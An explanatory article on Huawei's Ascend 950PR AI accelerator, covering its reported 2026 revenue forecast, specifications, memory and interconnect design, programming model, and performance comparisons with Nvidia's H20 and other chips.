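# Huawei's Ascend 950PR and the orders behind its 2026 AI chip revenue forecast

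## What did Huawei forecast for 2026, and what is the chip behind it?

The Ascend 950PR is an AI accelerator, a processor for the large volumes of arithmetic that AI models need. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designed it and launched in March 2026. The buyers are mostly Chinese internet and cloud companies, which until recently got most of their AI chips from Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the world market.

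The Financial Times reported on 1 May 2026, in *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*, that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The newspaper put the growth at "at least 60 per cent", which is consistent with the 60% increase between the two figures. Huawei based its forecast on orders it had already received, and the majority of this year's orders were for the 950PR. "Majority" here could refer to the number of chips or their value, and could mean any share above half.

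According to the same article, Nvidia sold $17.1 billion of chips in China in its fiscal year 2025, which ended in January of that year. The article also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese suppliers would sell about $21 billion of AI chips in China in 2026, so $12 billion would give Huawei a little over half of those sales.

Zijing Wu, whose byline appears with the story on the aggregator page *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*, attributed the forecast to two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. None of the figures are official, and Huawei did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Wu cited no other source for the 2025 figure, so the growth rate also depends on those two people. In a Reuters summary published that day, Fabiola Arámburo wrote that the agency could not immediately verify the report.

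Later articles repeat the $12 billion figure without independently confirming it, and some add details that Wu did not report. Tom's Hardware, in *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, linked the orders behind the forecast to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, but Wu had not named any buyers. The Deep Dive, in *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue*, wrote that the orders followed the release of V4, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late April. Wu had written only that DeepSeek worked with the 950PR for V4. The Information, a technology news site, had reported bulk orders for the chip weeks before V4's release, so at least some of the orders came before it.

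### Orders, shipments and revenue

An order is a customer's commitment to buy, and a shipment is a delivery of finished chips. Accounting rules generally let a seller record revenue only once control of the goods has passed to the buyer, which for hardware usually means on delivery. Suppose a cloud company orders 10,000 chips in April 2026, and Huawei delivers 6,000 by December and the rest in February. Huawei's 2026 orders would include all 10,000 chips, but its 2026 revenue would come only from the 6,000 delivered that year. If the customer cancelled the remaining 4,000 in January, that part of the order would never become revenue.

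The Deep Dive correctly described the $12 billion as a projection from current orders, not confirmed revenue. The forecast is probably not just the total of those orders, because the Financial Times' sources said it could rise if Huawei's production grew faster than the company had projected. It seems to depend also on how many chips Huawei expects to deliver by the end of the year, with some demand left unmet.

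Press reports also use the word "orders" for plans and inquiries. In late March, two people told Reuters that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to place orders, according to *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026), a Reuters dispatch carried by BNN Bloomberg. On 29 April, Reuters wrote that the big internet firms were "reaching out to Huawei about new chip orders". Of these three reports, only The Information's described purchases that customers had already made. The figure of 750,000 chips that many articles give for the 950PR in 2026 is Huawei's shipment plan, as unnamed people described it to Reuters, and not a count of orders.

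### What an AI accelerator does

Huawei's teaching slides, *Atlas AI Computing Platform*, define AI chips, or AI accelerators, as modules that process massive computing tasks in AI applications. These tasks are mostly multiplication. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and to run it a computer multiplies large tables of them by numbers that represent the text. An accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they grew out of graphics cards, and Huawei calls its own NPUs (neural processing units).

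Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters little by little as it processes enormous amounts of text, which for a leading model occupies thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. In inference, the finished model answers queries and carries out tasks. Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for inference. According to the Financial Times, the company is betting that inference, which is technically easier, will become the larger source of demand as applications such as AI agents spread. A developer can use different suppliers for the two. DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei's chips, but people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that most of its training took place on Nvidia's.

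Inference has two stages, and the design of the 950PR follows from the difference between them. In the prefill stage, the model reads the whole prompt at once, and in the decode stage it writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The speed of prefill depends mainly on how fast the chip calculates, while the speed of decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can move to and from its memory each second.

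A rough calculation shows why. It assumes a model with 70 billion parameters that fills 35 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and an imaginary chip that performs one quadrillion operations a second (1 PFLOPS) and reads one terabyte a second (1 TB/s) from memory. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens requires 1.4 quadrillion, which take the chip 1.4 seconds. Reading the parameters from memory takes 0.035 seconds, and one reading can serve the whole prompt. In prefill, the arithmetic therefore takes 40 times as long as the reading.

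Generating each token of the answer takes only 0.00014 seconds of arithmetic, but the chip must also read all 35 GB of parameters again, which takes 0.035 seconds. That is 250 times as long as the arithmetic, so a single user gets at most about 29 tokens a second, however fast the chip can multiply. Real systems get more tokens from each reading by serving many users together, because the chip can read the parameters once to produce a token for each of them. Long conversations slow generation further because the chip must also keep rereading the KV cache, its stored data on the earlier text.

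Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave this difference as the reason for making two versions when he announced the chip in his keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). The 950PR is for prefill and for recommendation systems, the software that chooses which products, videos or posts a user sees. Both need a lot of parallel arithmetic but less bandwidth, so cheaper, slower memory is enough. The 950DT pairs the same compute die with faster memory, for decode and training.

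The fast kind of memory is HBM, or high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, manufacturers make it by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Both sit on an interposer, a base with very dense wiring that gives the data thousands of short paths. Conventional memory connects through a circuit board and has much less bandwidth. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, as a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably not HBM.

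At the same bandwidth, a chip can read more parameters per second if each one uses fewer bits. The formats FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4 bits per number. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* relays an example from the Chinese portal 163.com, in which a model of 70 billion parameters that normally needs 140 GB of memory fits into 35 GB with FP4. The hypothetical chip above would generate only about seven tokens a second with the 140 GB version. Shorter numbers also speed up the arithmetic, and Huawei rates the 950 design at twice as many operations per second in FP4 as in FP8. But four bits can represent only sixteen values, and careless rounding to so few makes a model's answers worse. A speed in PFLOPS therefore means little without the number format.

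Developers usually program an accelerator through a layer of tools and ready-made routines, which is CUDA for Nvidia's chips and CANN for Huawei's. A company with years of CUDA code has to adapt and retune it for Ascend chips, which can cost more than cheaper chips would save. The Financial Times reported that CANN started a decade after CUDA, that users complain it is difficult, and that developers still see a significant disadvantage. In his keynote, Xu promised to make most of CANN open source. He also said that the 950 series, unlike earlier Ascend chips that only apply one instruction to a whole block of numbers, adds a mode in which many small threads each handle their own piece of data, as in CUDA programs. Reuters' sources said in March that customers were much happier with the 950PR because it was more compatible with CUDA.

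It is hard to tell how many people program in CANN. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported more than four million developers. In September, David Wang, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, cited 5,270 monthly active developers for the company's AI chip ecosystem, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The two figures almost certainly measure different things, and the smaller one is closer to the number of active developers.

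### Why Huawei designs its own chips

Huawei released its first Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019, years before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole in October 2022, so export controls are not why it started making them. The controls explain why Huawei has a large home market to itself and why it now has to find Chinese manufacturers and memory for its designs.

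American firms need a US government license to sell China AI chips above certain performance thresholds. Nvidia's previous-generation H200 has nine times the processing power that the thresholds allow, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The US government licensed H200 sales to China, but none had shipped by the time of the Financial Times report in May because American and Chinese rules on where customers could use the chips conflicted.

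The controls also cover the machines that make chips. Epoch AI expects that without the most advanced lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, China's leading contract chipmaker SMIC will stay at roughly the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade. Tom's Hardware noted in *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* that US sanctions also bar Huawei from the advanced production lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and from the packaging lines where TSMC joins processors to HBM. Exporting HBM to China as a separate product is also banned, and the Council on Foreign Relations points out that this includes the HBM3e memory inside an H200.

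Huawei has been able to use stockpiled foreign parts in its AI chips. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix. In Epoch AI's model, the stockpile runs out in 2026. The 950PR therefore arrives when Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC and domestic memory.

Xu repeated in the keynote that the Chinese mainland would lag in semiconductor manufacturing "for a relatively long time". To compensate, Huawei links very large numbers of weaker chips so that they work as one machine, which it calls a SuperPoD. This is only worthwhile if the chips exchange data quickly, and most of the speech was about the connections between them.

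### From roadmap to mass production

Xu gave the speech on 18 September 2025 at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. Huawei had never before published a long-range plan for its AI chips. The 950PR was to be available in the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT in the fourth. The Ascend 960 would follow in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the Ascend 970 in the fourth quarter of 2028, with computing power doubling at each generation. Tom's Hardware put both versions of the 950 in early 2026, but Huawei's own text puts them three quarters apart.

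A year later Huawei moved part of the plan forward. On 17 September 2026, Wang announced that the 960 would also come in two versions, the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The 960DT, the version for training, is now due three quarters earlier than the original date, and this time it comes before the cheaper PR version. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), an Associated Press report, added that the 970 and a new 980 series are due in 2028 and 2029. The analyst Jon Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, noted that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand.

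Huawei launched the 950PR in the quarter it had announced. Customers received samples in January 2026, according to Reuters' sources. On 20 March, Huawei presented the chip at its China Partner Conference in Shenzhen, along with the first product to use it, a plug-in card called the Atlas 350. Tom's Hardware described the card in *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. Reports differ on when mass production began.

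| Report | Date of report | Start of mass production |
|---|---|---|
| BNN Bloomberg (Reuters) | 27 March 2026 | Due in April |
| The Information | Some weeks before V4's release in late April | Due "this month" |
| Reuters | 29 April 2026 | April, according to Huawei's plans |
| Financial Times | 1 May 2026 | March |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Already under way in the first quarter |

The April dates all come from accounts of what Huawei planned, and even the Reuters report of 29 April appears to restate the plan from March. The Financial Times's March date carries somewhat more weight because the paper was reporting something that had already happened. Epoch AI's date, the first quarter, is consistent with March, but Epoch AI does not explain how it arrived at it. March is better supported than April, though the two dates differ by a few weeks at most.

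A larger uncertainty is whether "mass production" means the first silicon wafers entering the factory in volume or the first finished chips leaving it. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a fresh wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months at TSMC for comparable chips. At that pace, wafers started in March would not become finished chips until November, while chips finished in March would have come from wafers started by about July 2025, before Huawei announced the chip. The second reading fits better with a plan to ship 750,000 units within the year, but none of the reports specifies which is meant.

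Reuters' sources expected full-scale deliveries in the second half of 2026. DeepSeek publicly supported that timing, saying the price of V4-Pro, the larger version of its model, could fall significantly in the second half once systems with the Ascend 950 "ship at scale". Most of the year's 950PR revenue would then come in the last six months. Because each chip takes eight months to make, a wafer that enters the factory after the end of April won't become a finished processor until 2027. Customers who rushed to order after V4's release could therefore add to Huawei's 2026 revenue only by taking chips that were already in production or in stock.

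## What are the chip's specifications?

In his 2025 keynote, Xu said the full Ascend 950 design runs at 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4. Huawei later listed two versions of the 950PR in its architecture white paper for the series. Both are slower than the full design because they have fewer working cores.

### The package

The 950PR combines several pieces of silicon. Two compute dies do the arithmetic, two input/output dies connect the chip to other chips, and the memory sits beside them. Chip designers often put input/output circuits on their own dies because these circuits gain little from the newest manufacturing processes and can be made with an older, cheaper one.

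The compute dies have 36 core groups in total, each with one matrix core (which Huawei calls a Cube core) and two vector cores. The matrix cores multiply small tables of numbers and supply most of the chip's speed. The vector cores handle operations on lists of numbers, such as adding two lists, finding the largest entry or computing exponentials. A language model needs both types of core because it rescales and normalises the results between its large multiplications.

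The previous generation had more cores. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on speeding up part of a language model's arithmetic on Ascend chips, describes an Ascend 910 with 48 matrix cores and 96 vector cores, split evenly between two dies. Each die also has 192 MB of L2 cache, fast on-chip memory for recently used data, while the 950's two compute dies share 128 MB. The hardware keeps the 950's shared cache consistent, so a core on one die can use data that the other die has fetched, and programmers can treat the pair as a single processor. The 950 package also includes eight small, Arm-compatible general-purpose cores.

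### Two versions and their speeds

Huawei's white paper figures for the 950PR are theoretical maximums.

| | 32-core version | 28-core version |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix cores / vector cores | 32 / 64 | 28 / 56 |
| FP4 | 1,784 TFLOPS | 1,561 TFLOPS |
| FP8 | 919 TFLOPS | 804 TFLOPS |
| FP16 and BF16 | 486 TFLOPS | 425 TFLOPS |
| TF32 | 243 TFLOPS | 212 TFLOPS |
| FP32, vector cores only | 27 TFLOPS | 23 TFLOPS |
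| Memory | 128 GB | 112 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.4 TB/s |
| L2 cache | 128 MB | 112 MB |

Both versions of the 950PR deliver 55.75 TFLOPS of FP4 compute per core group. At that rate, a chip with all 36 groups would reach 2,007 TFLOPS, about the advertised 2 PFLOPS. No 950PR on Huawei's list has 36 groups, and only the top version of the 950DT does. The 950PR with 32 groups is about 11% slower than the full design, and the one with 28 is about 22% slower. Reaching the advertised 1 PFLOPS in FP8 would take at least 35 groups.

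Reduced chips seem to be the norm even in Huawei's 950DT servers. Huawei rates the eight-chip Atlas 650E at 12.48 PFLOPS in FP4, or 1.56 PFLOPS per chip, which is the speed of 28 core groups. It rates the 64-chip cabinet of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD at 114.1 PFLOPS, or 1.78 PFLOPS per chip, which is the speed of 32 core groups.

Huawei's published speeds of 486 TFLOPS in FP16, 919 in FP8 and 1,784 in FP4 combine the chip's matrix and vector cores. The matrix cores double in speed from FP16 to FP8 and again from FP8 to FP4, but the vector cores get no faster below FP16, so the totals don't quite double. Because only the matrix speed changes between FP8 and FP4, and it doubles, the difference of 865 TFLOPS between those totals must be the matrix speed in FP8. Half of that, about 432, is the matrix speed in FP16. The remaining 54 TFLOPS in the FP16 total come from the vector cores and are twice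 their FP32 speed of 27, as expected for numbers half as long.

A program that only multiplies matrices can therefore use at most about 97% of the rated speed in FP4 and 89% in FP16. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that a change in how Huawei calculates peak performance appears to account for a quarter of the 80 TFLOPS improvement in FP16 between two earlier chips, the original Ascend 910 and its successor, the 910B.

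The same figures, combined with Huawei's documents for programmers, also give the clock speed. The documents refer to the design only as "NPU architecture version 351x", but the *FAQ* for CATLASS, a library of matrix routines for Ascend chips, gives 3510 as the architecture number of the 950PR and 950DT, so they apply to this chip. According to Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x*, a matrix core multiplies two 16-by-16 tables of FP16 numbers in one clock cycle, which takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. To reach 13.5 TFLOPS, its share of the 432, a core has to do this 1.65 billion times a second, a clock speed of 1.65 GHz.

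Each core of the original Ascend 910 from 2019 also had 4,096 multiplying units, running at 1.0 GHz, according to the semiconductor research firm TechInsights. Each matrix core therefore still does the same amount of FP16 work per cycle, and its higher rating comes from a faster clock and shorter number formats. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

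### Why some cores are switched off

Large dies often have manufacturing defects. A stray particle or a printing error can ruin one core and leave the rest intact. To avoid wasting the whole die, the maker disables the faulty core and sells the chip with a lower rating. It also disables good cores in chips that have more than the rating calls for, so that every customer gets the same product.

If each of the 36 core groups had a 5% chance of being defective, independently of the others, all 36 would work in about 16% of chips, and at least 32 would work in about 97%. Almost every chip would have at least 28 working groups. The 5% rate is illustrative, not an estimate of the real defect rate. At that rate, requiring 32 working groups instead of 36 would let the maker sell about six times as many chips from the same number of wafers.

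Huawei probably had similar reasons in the past. The 910B has fewer cores than the original 910, likely because of limits on yield (the share of chips that work) or production capacity, according to the Georgetown center.

The 28-core version has seven eighths of the other version's cores, memory, memory bandwidth and cache. Faulty cores do not fully explain this, because a broken core would not reduce the memory. The full memory may consist of eight 16 GB units, of which the smaller version uses seven. Huawei may have wanted a cheaper product with the same balance between arithmetic and memory, or a way to use packages with a faulty memory unit.

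### Number formats

The matrix cores accept several formats besides FP16 and FP8. BF16 uses 16 bits, like FP16, but covers a wider range with fewer significant digits, which makes it popular for training. TF32 stores numbers in 32 bits and multiplies them with reduced precision. INT8 holds 8-bit whole numbers and runs at the same speed as FP8.

The FP4 speeds in the table are for MXFP4, in which each block of 32 numbers has its own scaling factor. A four-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, and is multiplied by its block's factor. If the factor is 1/64, the 6 stands for about 0.094 and the 0.5 for about 0.008, which suits a block of weights that are all close to zero. Each factor takes up 8 bits, or a quarter of a bit per number, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 37 GB in MXFP4, compared with 35 GB without the factors. MXFP8 uses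 the same method for 8-bit numbers.

HiF8 is Huawei's own 8-bit format. Xu said that it offers precision close to FP16 and efficiency comparable to FP8. Eight bits can distinguish at most 256 values, against 65,536 for sixteen bits, so the claim about precision can be true only of the quality of a model's answers, not of individual numbers. HiF8 runs at the same speed as FP8 on the 950PR, but Nvidia's chips do not support it. A customer with both kinds of chip would have to keep two versions of a model or use a format that both support.

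Huawei's 351x document lists HiF8 and FP8 among the matrix core's formats but omits MXFP4. The list is probably incomplete. The chip evidently supports MXFP4, since the *CHANGELOG* of CANN's developer kit records new matrix routines for MXFP4 and MXFP8, which halve memory use and double throughput. HiF4, Huawei's own 4-bit format, comes only with the Ascend 960.

### Links to other chips

The 950PR exchanges data with other chips over UnifiedBus, a connection standard that Huawei developed and calls LingQu in Chinese. The chip has 72 lanes, grouped into 18 ports of four, and each lane carries 112 gigabits a second in each direction. Each port therefore carries 56 GB/s each way, and all 18 carry 1,008 GB/s each way, or 2,016 GB/s with both directions added together. Huawei's announcements give this combined total as 2 TB/s, which Xu described as 2.5 times the figure for the 910C.

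Huawei's network paper *UB-Mesh* (2025) describes an NPU with the same number of lanes. One reason it gives for a common standard is that server designers can shift bandwidth between NPU-to-NPU connections and connections to ordinary processors, because both use the same kind of link. The 950's ports can also carry two older standards. PCIe, the usual connection between a plug-in card and its server, takes four ports, and a pair of Ethernet links takes two. A chip that uses all of these has 12 ports left for UnifiedBus, which provide 1,344 GB/s.

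In practice, a chip's interconnect bandwidth often depends on how many other chips it connects to. Huawei lists 784 GB/s for each chip in a single Atlas 650E server and 1.68 TB/s when two servers work as a pair. These figures equal the bandwidth of seven and fifteen ports, one for each of the other chips in a group of eight or sixteen. These servers use the 950DT, which shares the 950PR's compute and input/output design, so the same calculation would apply to a 950PR server.

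### The Atlas 350 card

The Atlas 350 card, on sale since its launch in March, uses the 28-core version of the chip. The right-hand column of the table lists its speeds, 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth. It also supports a 6-bit format, MXFP6, at the same speed as FP8. Its memory detects and corrects errors. The card is two slots wide and draws just under 600 W at most. It has no fan, so the server has to blow enough air through it to cool it.

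The card connects to its server over PCIe at 128 GB/s, counting both directions. A separate connector links it directly to other Atlas 350s over UnifiedBus, in groups of two or four:

| Group | Ports used on each card | Bandwidth per card, both directions | Bandwidth between any two cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cards | 4 | 424 GB/s | 424 GB/s |
| Four cards | 3 | 318 GB/s | 106 GB/s |

In a group of four, each card has one port for each of the other three. Sending 10 GB from one card to another takes about 0.05 seconds in a pair and 0.19 seconds over the direct link in a group of four. Four cards together have 448 GB of memory, but the connection between any two of them is slower than the PCIe connection to the server. The card's interconnect bandwidth is about a fifth of the full chip's 2 TB/s, which Tom's Hardware gave as the card's figure.

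At the launch, Huawei advertised the card as 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China under the export controls. Reports set this ratio beside the card's FP4 speed of 1.56 PFLOPS, and Tom's Hardware objected that nobody can verify it because the H20 doesn't natively support FP4. But the ratio matches the FP16 ratings, which are 425 TFLOPS for Huawei's card and 148 TFLOPS for the H20. Huawei was therefore probably making a fair comparison of FP16 speeds, which press coverage attached to the wrong format. The Atlas 350 also uses 200 W more than the H20.

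### SIMD and SIMT

Earlier Ascend chips use SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data"), which processes data in blocks. A vector core takes in 256 bytes at a time, or 64 FP32 numbers, so adding two lists of 1,000 numbers takes 16 rounds. In the last round, only 40 of the 64 places hold data, and the program supplies a mask so that the core ignores the other 24.

The 950 keeps this method and makes it more efficient. On the older chips, each instruction reads its numbers from the vector core's working memory, the Unified Buffer, and writes the result back there. A program that subtracts a constant from a list, computes the exponentials and multiplies them by another constant therefore needs three reads and three writes. The 950 needs only one of each, because it can keep the intermediate results in registers, small stores right next to the arithmetic units. *CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues,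 2026), a Huawei paper on writing Ascend code with AI agents, adds that the new vector cores can issue two instructions at once. As a result, the buffer's speed is less often the limit.

SIMD is awkward when the numbers are scattered in memory. A recommendation system, for example, stores a row of numbers for every product and user in an enormous table, and each request must collect a few hundred rows from unpredictable places. For such work, the 950 adds a CUDA-like mode called SIMT ("single instruction, multiple threads"). The programmer writes instructions for one thread, and the hardware runs many copies of it, each working out the address of its own data.

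Each vector core can run up to 2,048 threads, in groups of 32 that Huawei, like Nvidia, calls warps. When one warp has to wait for data, the core switches to another that is ready. All threads share 128 KB of registers, so each thread gets 16 registers if there are 2,048 threads, 32 if there are 1,024, and 127 if there are 256 or fewer. Programmers have to choose between running more threads, which hides memory delays better, and running fewer threads that can each do more complicated work.

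Pan and colleagues use SIMT only where the addresses depend on the data and are not next to each other, and use SIMD for everything else. A program can also combine the two, with SIMT threads first gathering scattered rows into on-chip memory and SIMD instructions then doing the arithmetic in bulk. Pan and colleagues note that SIMD can also handle many irregular access patterns and that moving data between the two stages takes time, so the gain from combining them depends on the workload.

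### Smaller memory accesses

The 950 reads memory in blocks of 128 bytes, while earlier Ascend chips read blocks of at least 512. Smaller blocks help threads that fetch scattered data, because each fetch brings in less unwanted data. For example, a table row of 64 FP16 numbers takes up 128 bytes. With 512-byte blocks, three quarters of each read would be wasted, and an Atlas 350 would get only 0.35 TB/s of useful data from its 1.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. With 128-byte blocks, it could in principle use all of that bandwidth, provided each row starts at the beginning of a block. The change makes no difference to a program that reads a model's weights from start to finish, since it needs all the neighbouring data anyway.

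### Direct paths between matrix and vector cores

Running a language model involves constantly moving data between the two kinds of core. For example, in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, the matrix core computes a table of scores. The vector cores turn the scores into weights that add up to one, and the matrix core then multiplies the weights by another table.

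On the previous generation, the cores could exchange these results only through global memory (the chip's main memory and L2 cache), according to Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 220x*. The matrix core wrote the scores to global memory and the vector core read them, then the weights went back the same way. For a 128 by 128 block with FP32 scores and FP16 weights, this created 192 KB of traffic. The 950 has a direct path from the matrix core's output buffer to the vector core's Unified Buffer, and another from the Unified Buffer to the matrix core's input side. The 192 KB no longer have to pass through global memory, which helps because the chip's main memory is comparatively slow.

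Huawei also removed some data paths, so programs can no longer load data directly from global memory into the matrix core's two innermost input buffers, or write from the core's L1 buffer back to global memory. Low-level code that used these paths must be changed to run on the 950, so customers who tuned their software for the 910 series will have to redo some of that work.

### How close this comes to CUDA

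Pan and colleagues describe one style of SIMT program as CUDA-like, with the same kind of thread function and a similar way of launching it. But such a program cannot call SIMD instructions, and the matrix cores, which supply most of the speed, still need Ascend-specific code. Developers can carry over the structure of an irregular CUDA routine more easily than before, but they cannot do the same with a finely tuned matrix multiplication.

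Published examples of Ascend code are also scarce, which makes it harder for AI models to help write it. In earlier tests that Pan and colleagues cite, language models' first attempts at a routine were correct at most 2.1% of the time for Ascend and 44% to 53% of the time for CUDA. Their system gives the models reference material on Ascend and lets them test and repair their code. By October 2026, it had produced 53 routines for the 950PR that passed all 1,060 standard tests and 98.3% of 4,240 hidden ones.

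## What work is the chip good at, and how fast is it in use?

The 950PR calculates much faster than it fetches data. Each second, its 32-core version can perform 919 trillion FP8 operations and read 1.6 trillion bytes from memory, or about 574 operations per byte. The Atlas 350 has the same ratio. A program that performs fewer operations per byte leaves the matrix cores waiting for data.

An FP8 weight occupies one byte, and the chip uses it in one multiplication and one addition for every token. If the chip reads the weight once and applies it to 287 tokens, it does 574 operations, which take as long as reading the weight from memory. A prompt of a few thousand tokens is far above that break-even point, so the 950PR's slow memory has little effect on prefill. When the chip writes an answer for a single user, it does only two operations per byte, so its matrix cores are busy about 0.35% of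 the time. FP4 barely changes the break-even point because it halves the size of the weights and roughly doubles the arithmetic speed.

The break-even point is higher for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's V4. Their layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. If a model sends each token to one in every 32 experts, a batch of 287 tokens gives each expert only about nine, and the batch must grow to about 9,200 tokens to give each expert 287. Operators therefore spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip holds a few and receives tokens for them from all users at once. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, credit this method for much of the lead that Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 system had in their tests.

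### What batching changes in decode

Suppose a chip has to read 40 GB of model weights to generate each token. A 950PR reads memory at 1.6 TB/s, so a single user gets at most 40 tokens a second. A 950DT, at 4 TB/s, can reach 100.

When a batch contains several users, the chip reads the weights once per step but reads each user's KV cache separately. If each cache takes up 1 GB, the chip must read 56 GB per step for a batch of 16 users. The 950PR can then do about 29 steps a second, so each user gets about 29 tokens a second and the whole batch gets 457.

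The chip's 128 GB of memory can hold the model's weights and 88 such conversations. With all 88 running, the chip reads its entire memory to generate one token for each user, which takes 0.08 seconds. Each user therefore gets 12.5 tokens a second, for a total of 1,100. The arithmetic for each step takes less than 0.01 seconds, so the memory fills up long before the matrix cores become the limit. A 950DT would run the same batch 2.5 times as fast.

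Model design can ease these limits. Shan and colleagues describe V4 as partly designed for inference on Ascend chips. V4 compresses the KV cache by storing one entry for every 4 or 128 tokens, depending on the layer, which makes the cache about 50 times smaller for a text of a million tokens. It also uses multi-token prediction, in which a small extra module predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. If each pass yields two tokens on average, the 40 GB model above generates up to 80 tokens a second on a 950PR. The gain is smaller in large batches, which leave less spare computing capacity for checking predictions.

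An operator can also run the two stages on different chips. A group of 950PRs processes the prompts and sends the resulting KV caches to chips with faster memory, which generate the answers. This suits services with long prompts and short answers, such as search over documents, where most of the work is prefill.

### Is HiBL 1.0 really HBM?

Huawei calls HiBL 1.0 its own HBM, but according to TrendForce, the company has not disclosed where or how the memory is made. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type common in phones and laptops.

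The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, at 1.6 TB/s. The lower bandwidth is consistent with LPDDR but does not rule out HBM. A stack of HBM2E, an older generation of HBM, has 1,024 data lines that each carry at least 3.2 gigabits a second, for a total of about 410 GB/s. Four stacks would also reach 1.6 TB/s.

Timing is better evidence, because in early 2026 CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing far too little HBM to supply hundreds of thousands of chips but was already making LPDDR in volume. Huawei also had a stockpile of Samsung HBM, but Epoch AI expects the company to use it in more 910Cs.

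The remaining evidence is a photograph that Epoch AI calls a "purported" image of the 950PR's package. The modules that look like memory are above and below the compute dies, too far away for the very short connections that HBM needs. This argument holds only if the image is genuine. Epoch AI also allows for a custom design between the two types, which Huawei could have ordered from a single supplier without following an industry standard.

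Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, treat the 950PR's memory as HBM. Huawei's monitoring tool listed 131,072 MB under "HBM-Usage" on the chip they tested, but this is weak evidence because the label only repeats Huawei's name for the memory. They also write that versions of the 950 differ in the height of their HBM stacks, though their tests ran on a working chip and could not show what was inside the package.

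No teardown of the 950PR appears to be public. For now, Epoch AI's explanation is more likely, mainly because it accounts for where so much memory could have come from. Which explanation is right affects how many chips Huawei can make, but a program gets at most 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth either way.

### The comparison with Nvidia's H20

Zhang Dixuan, who heads Huawei's Ascend computing business, made the comparison with the H20, according to TrendForce. Huawei's ratio of 2.87 matches only the two cards' FP16 ratings. In FP8, the Atlas 350 is 2.72 times as fast as the H20, which Nvidia rates at 296 TFLOPS. The Atlas 350's FP4 speed is 5.3 times the H20's FP8 speed.

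By July, *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) was reporting the claim more broadly, as 2.87 times the H20's "inference performance". Inference includes decode, where the H20 has the advantage because it reads 4 TB/s from memory. That is 2.86 times as much as the Atlas 350, a lead almost exactly as large as Huawei's in arithmetic.

The table compares the 950 series with three Nvidia chips. The Nvidia speeds exclude the gain from sparsity, a feature that doubles the rated speed for models in which half the weights are zero. The last column gives the upper limit on speed for one user of the 40 GB model.

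| Chip | FP8, TFLOPS | Bandwidth, TB/s | Operations per byte | Tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 350 | 804 | 1.4 | 574 | 35 |
| 950PR, 32 cores | 919 | 1.6 | 574 | 40 |
| 950DT, full version | About 1,000 | 4.0 | About 250 | 100 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 74 | 100 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 591 | 84 |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 (server) | About 1,000 | 1.6 | About 625 | 40 |

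If both cards ran at their rated speeds, a single request to that model with a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer would take the H20 about half as long as the Atlas 350. The Atlas 350 would read the prompt in 1.0 seconds and the H20 in 2.7. The Atlas 350 would then need 14.3 seconds to write the answer, and the H20 would need 5.0. The Atlas 350 would finish first only if the answer were shorter than about 90 tokens. Batching raises the throughput of both cards, but the H20 still writes answers faster as long as memory is the limit.

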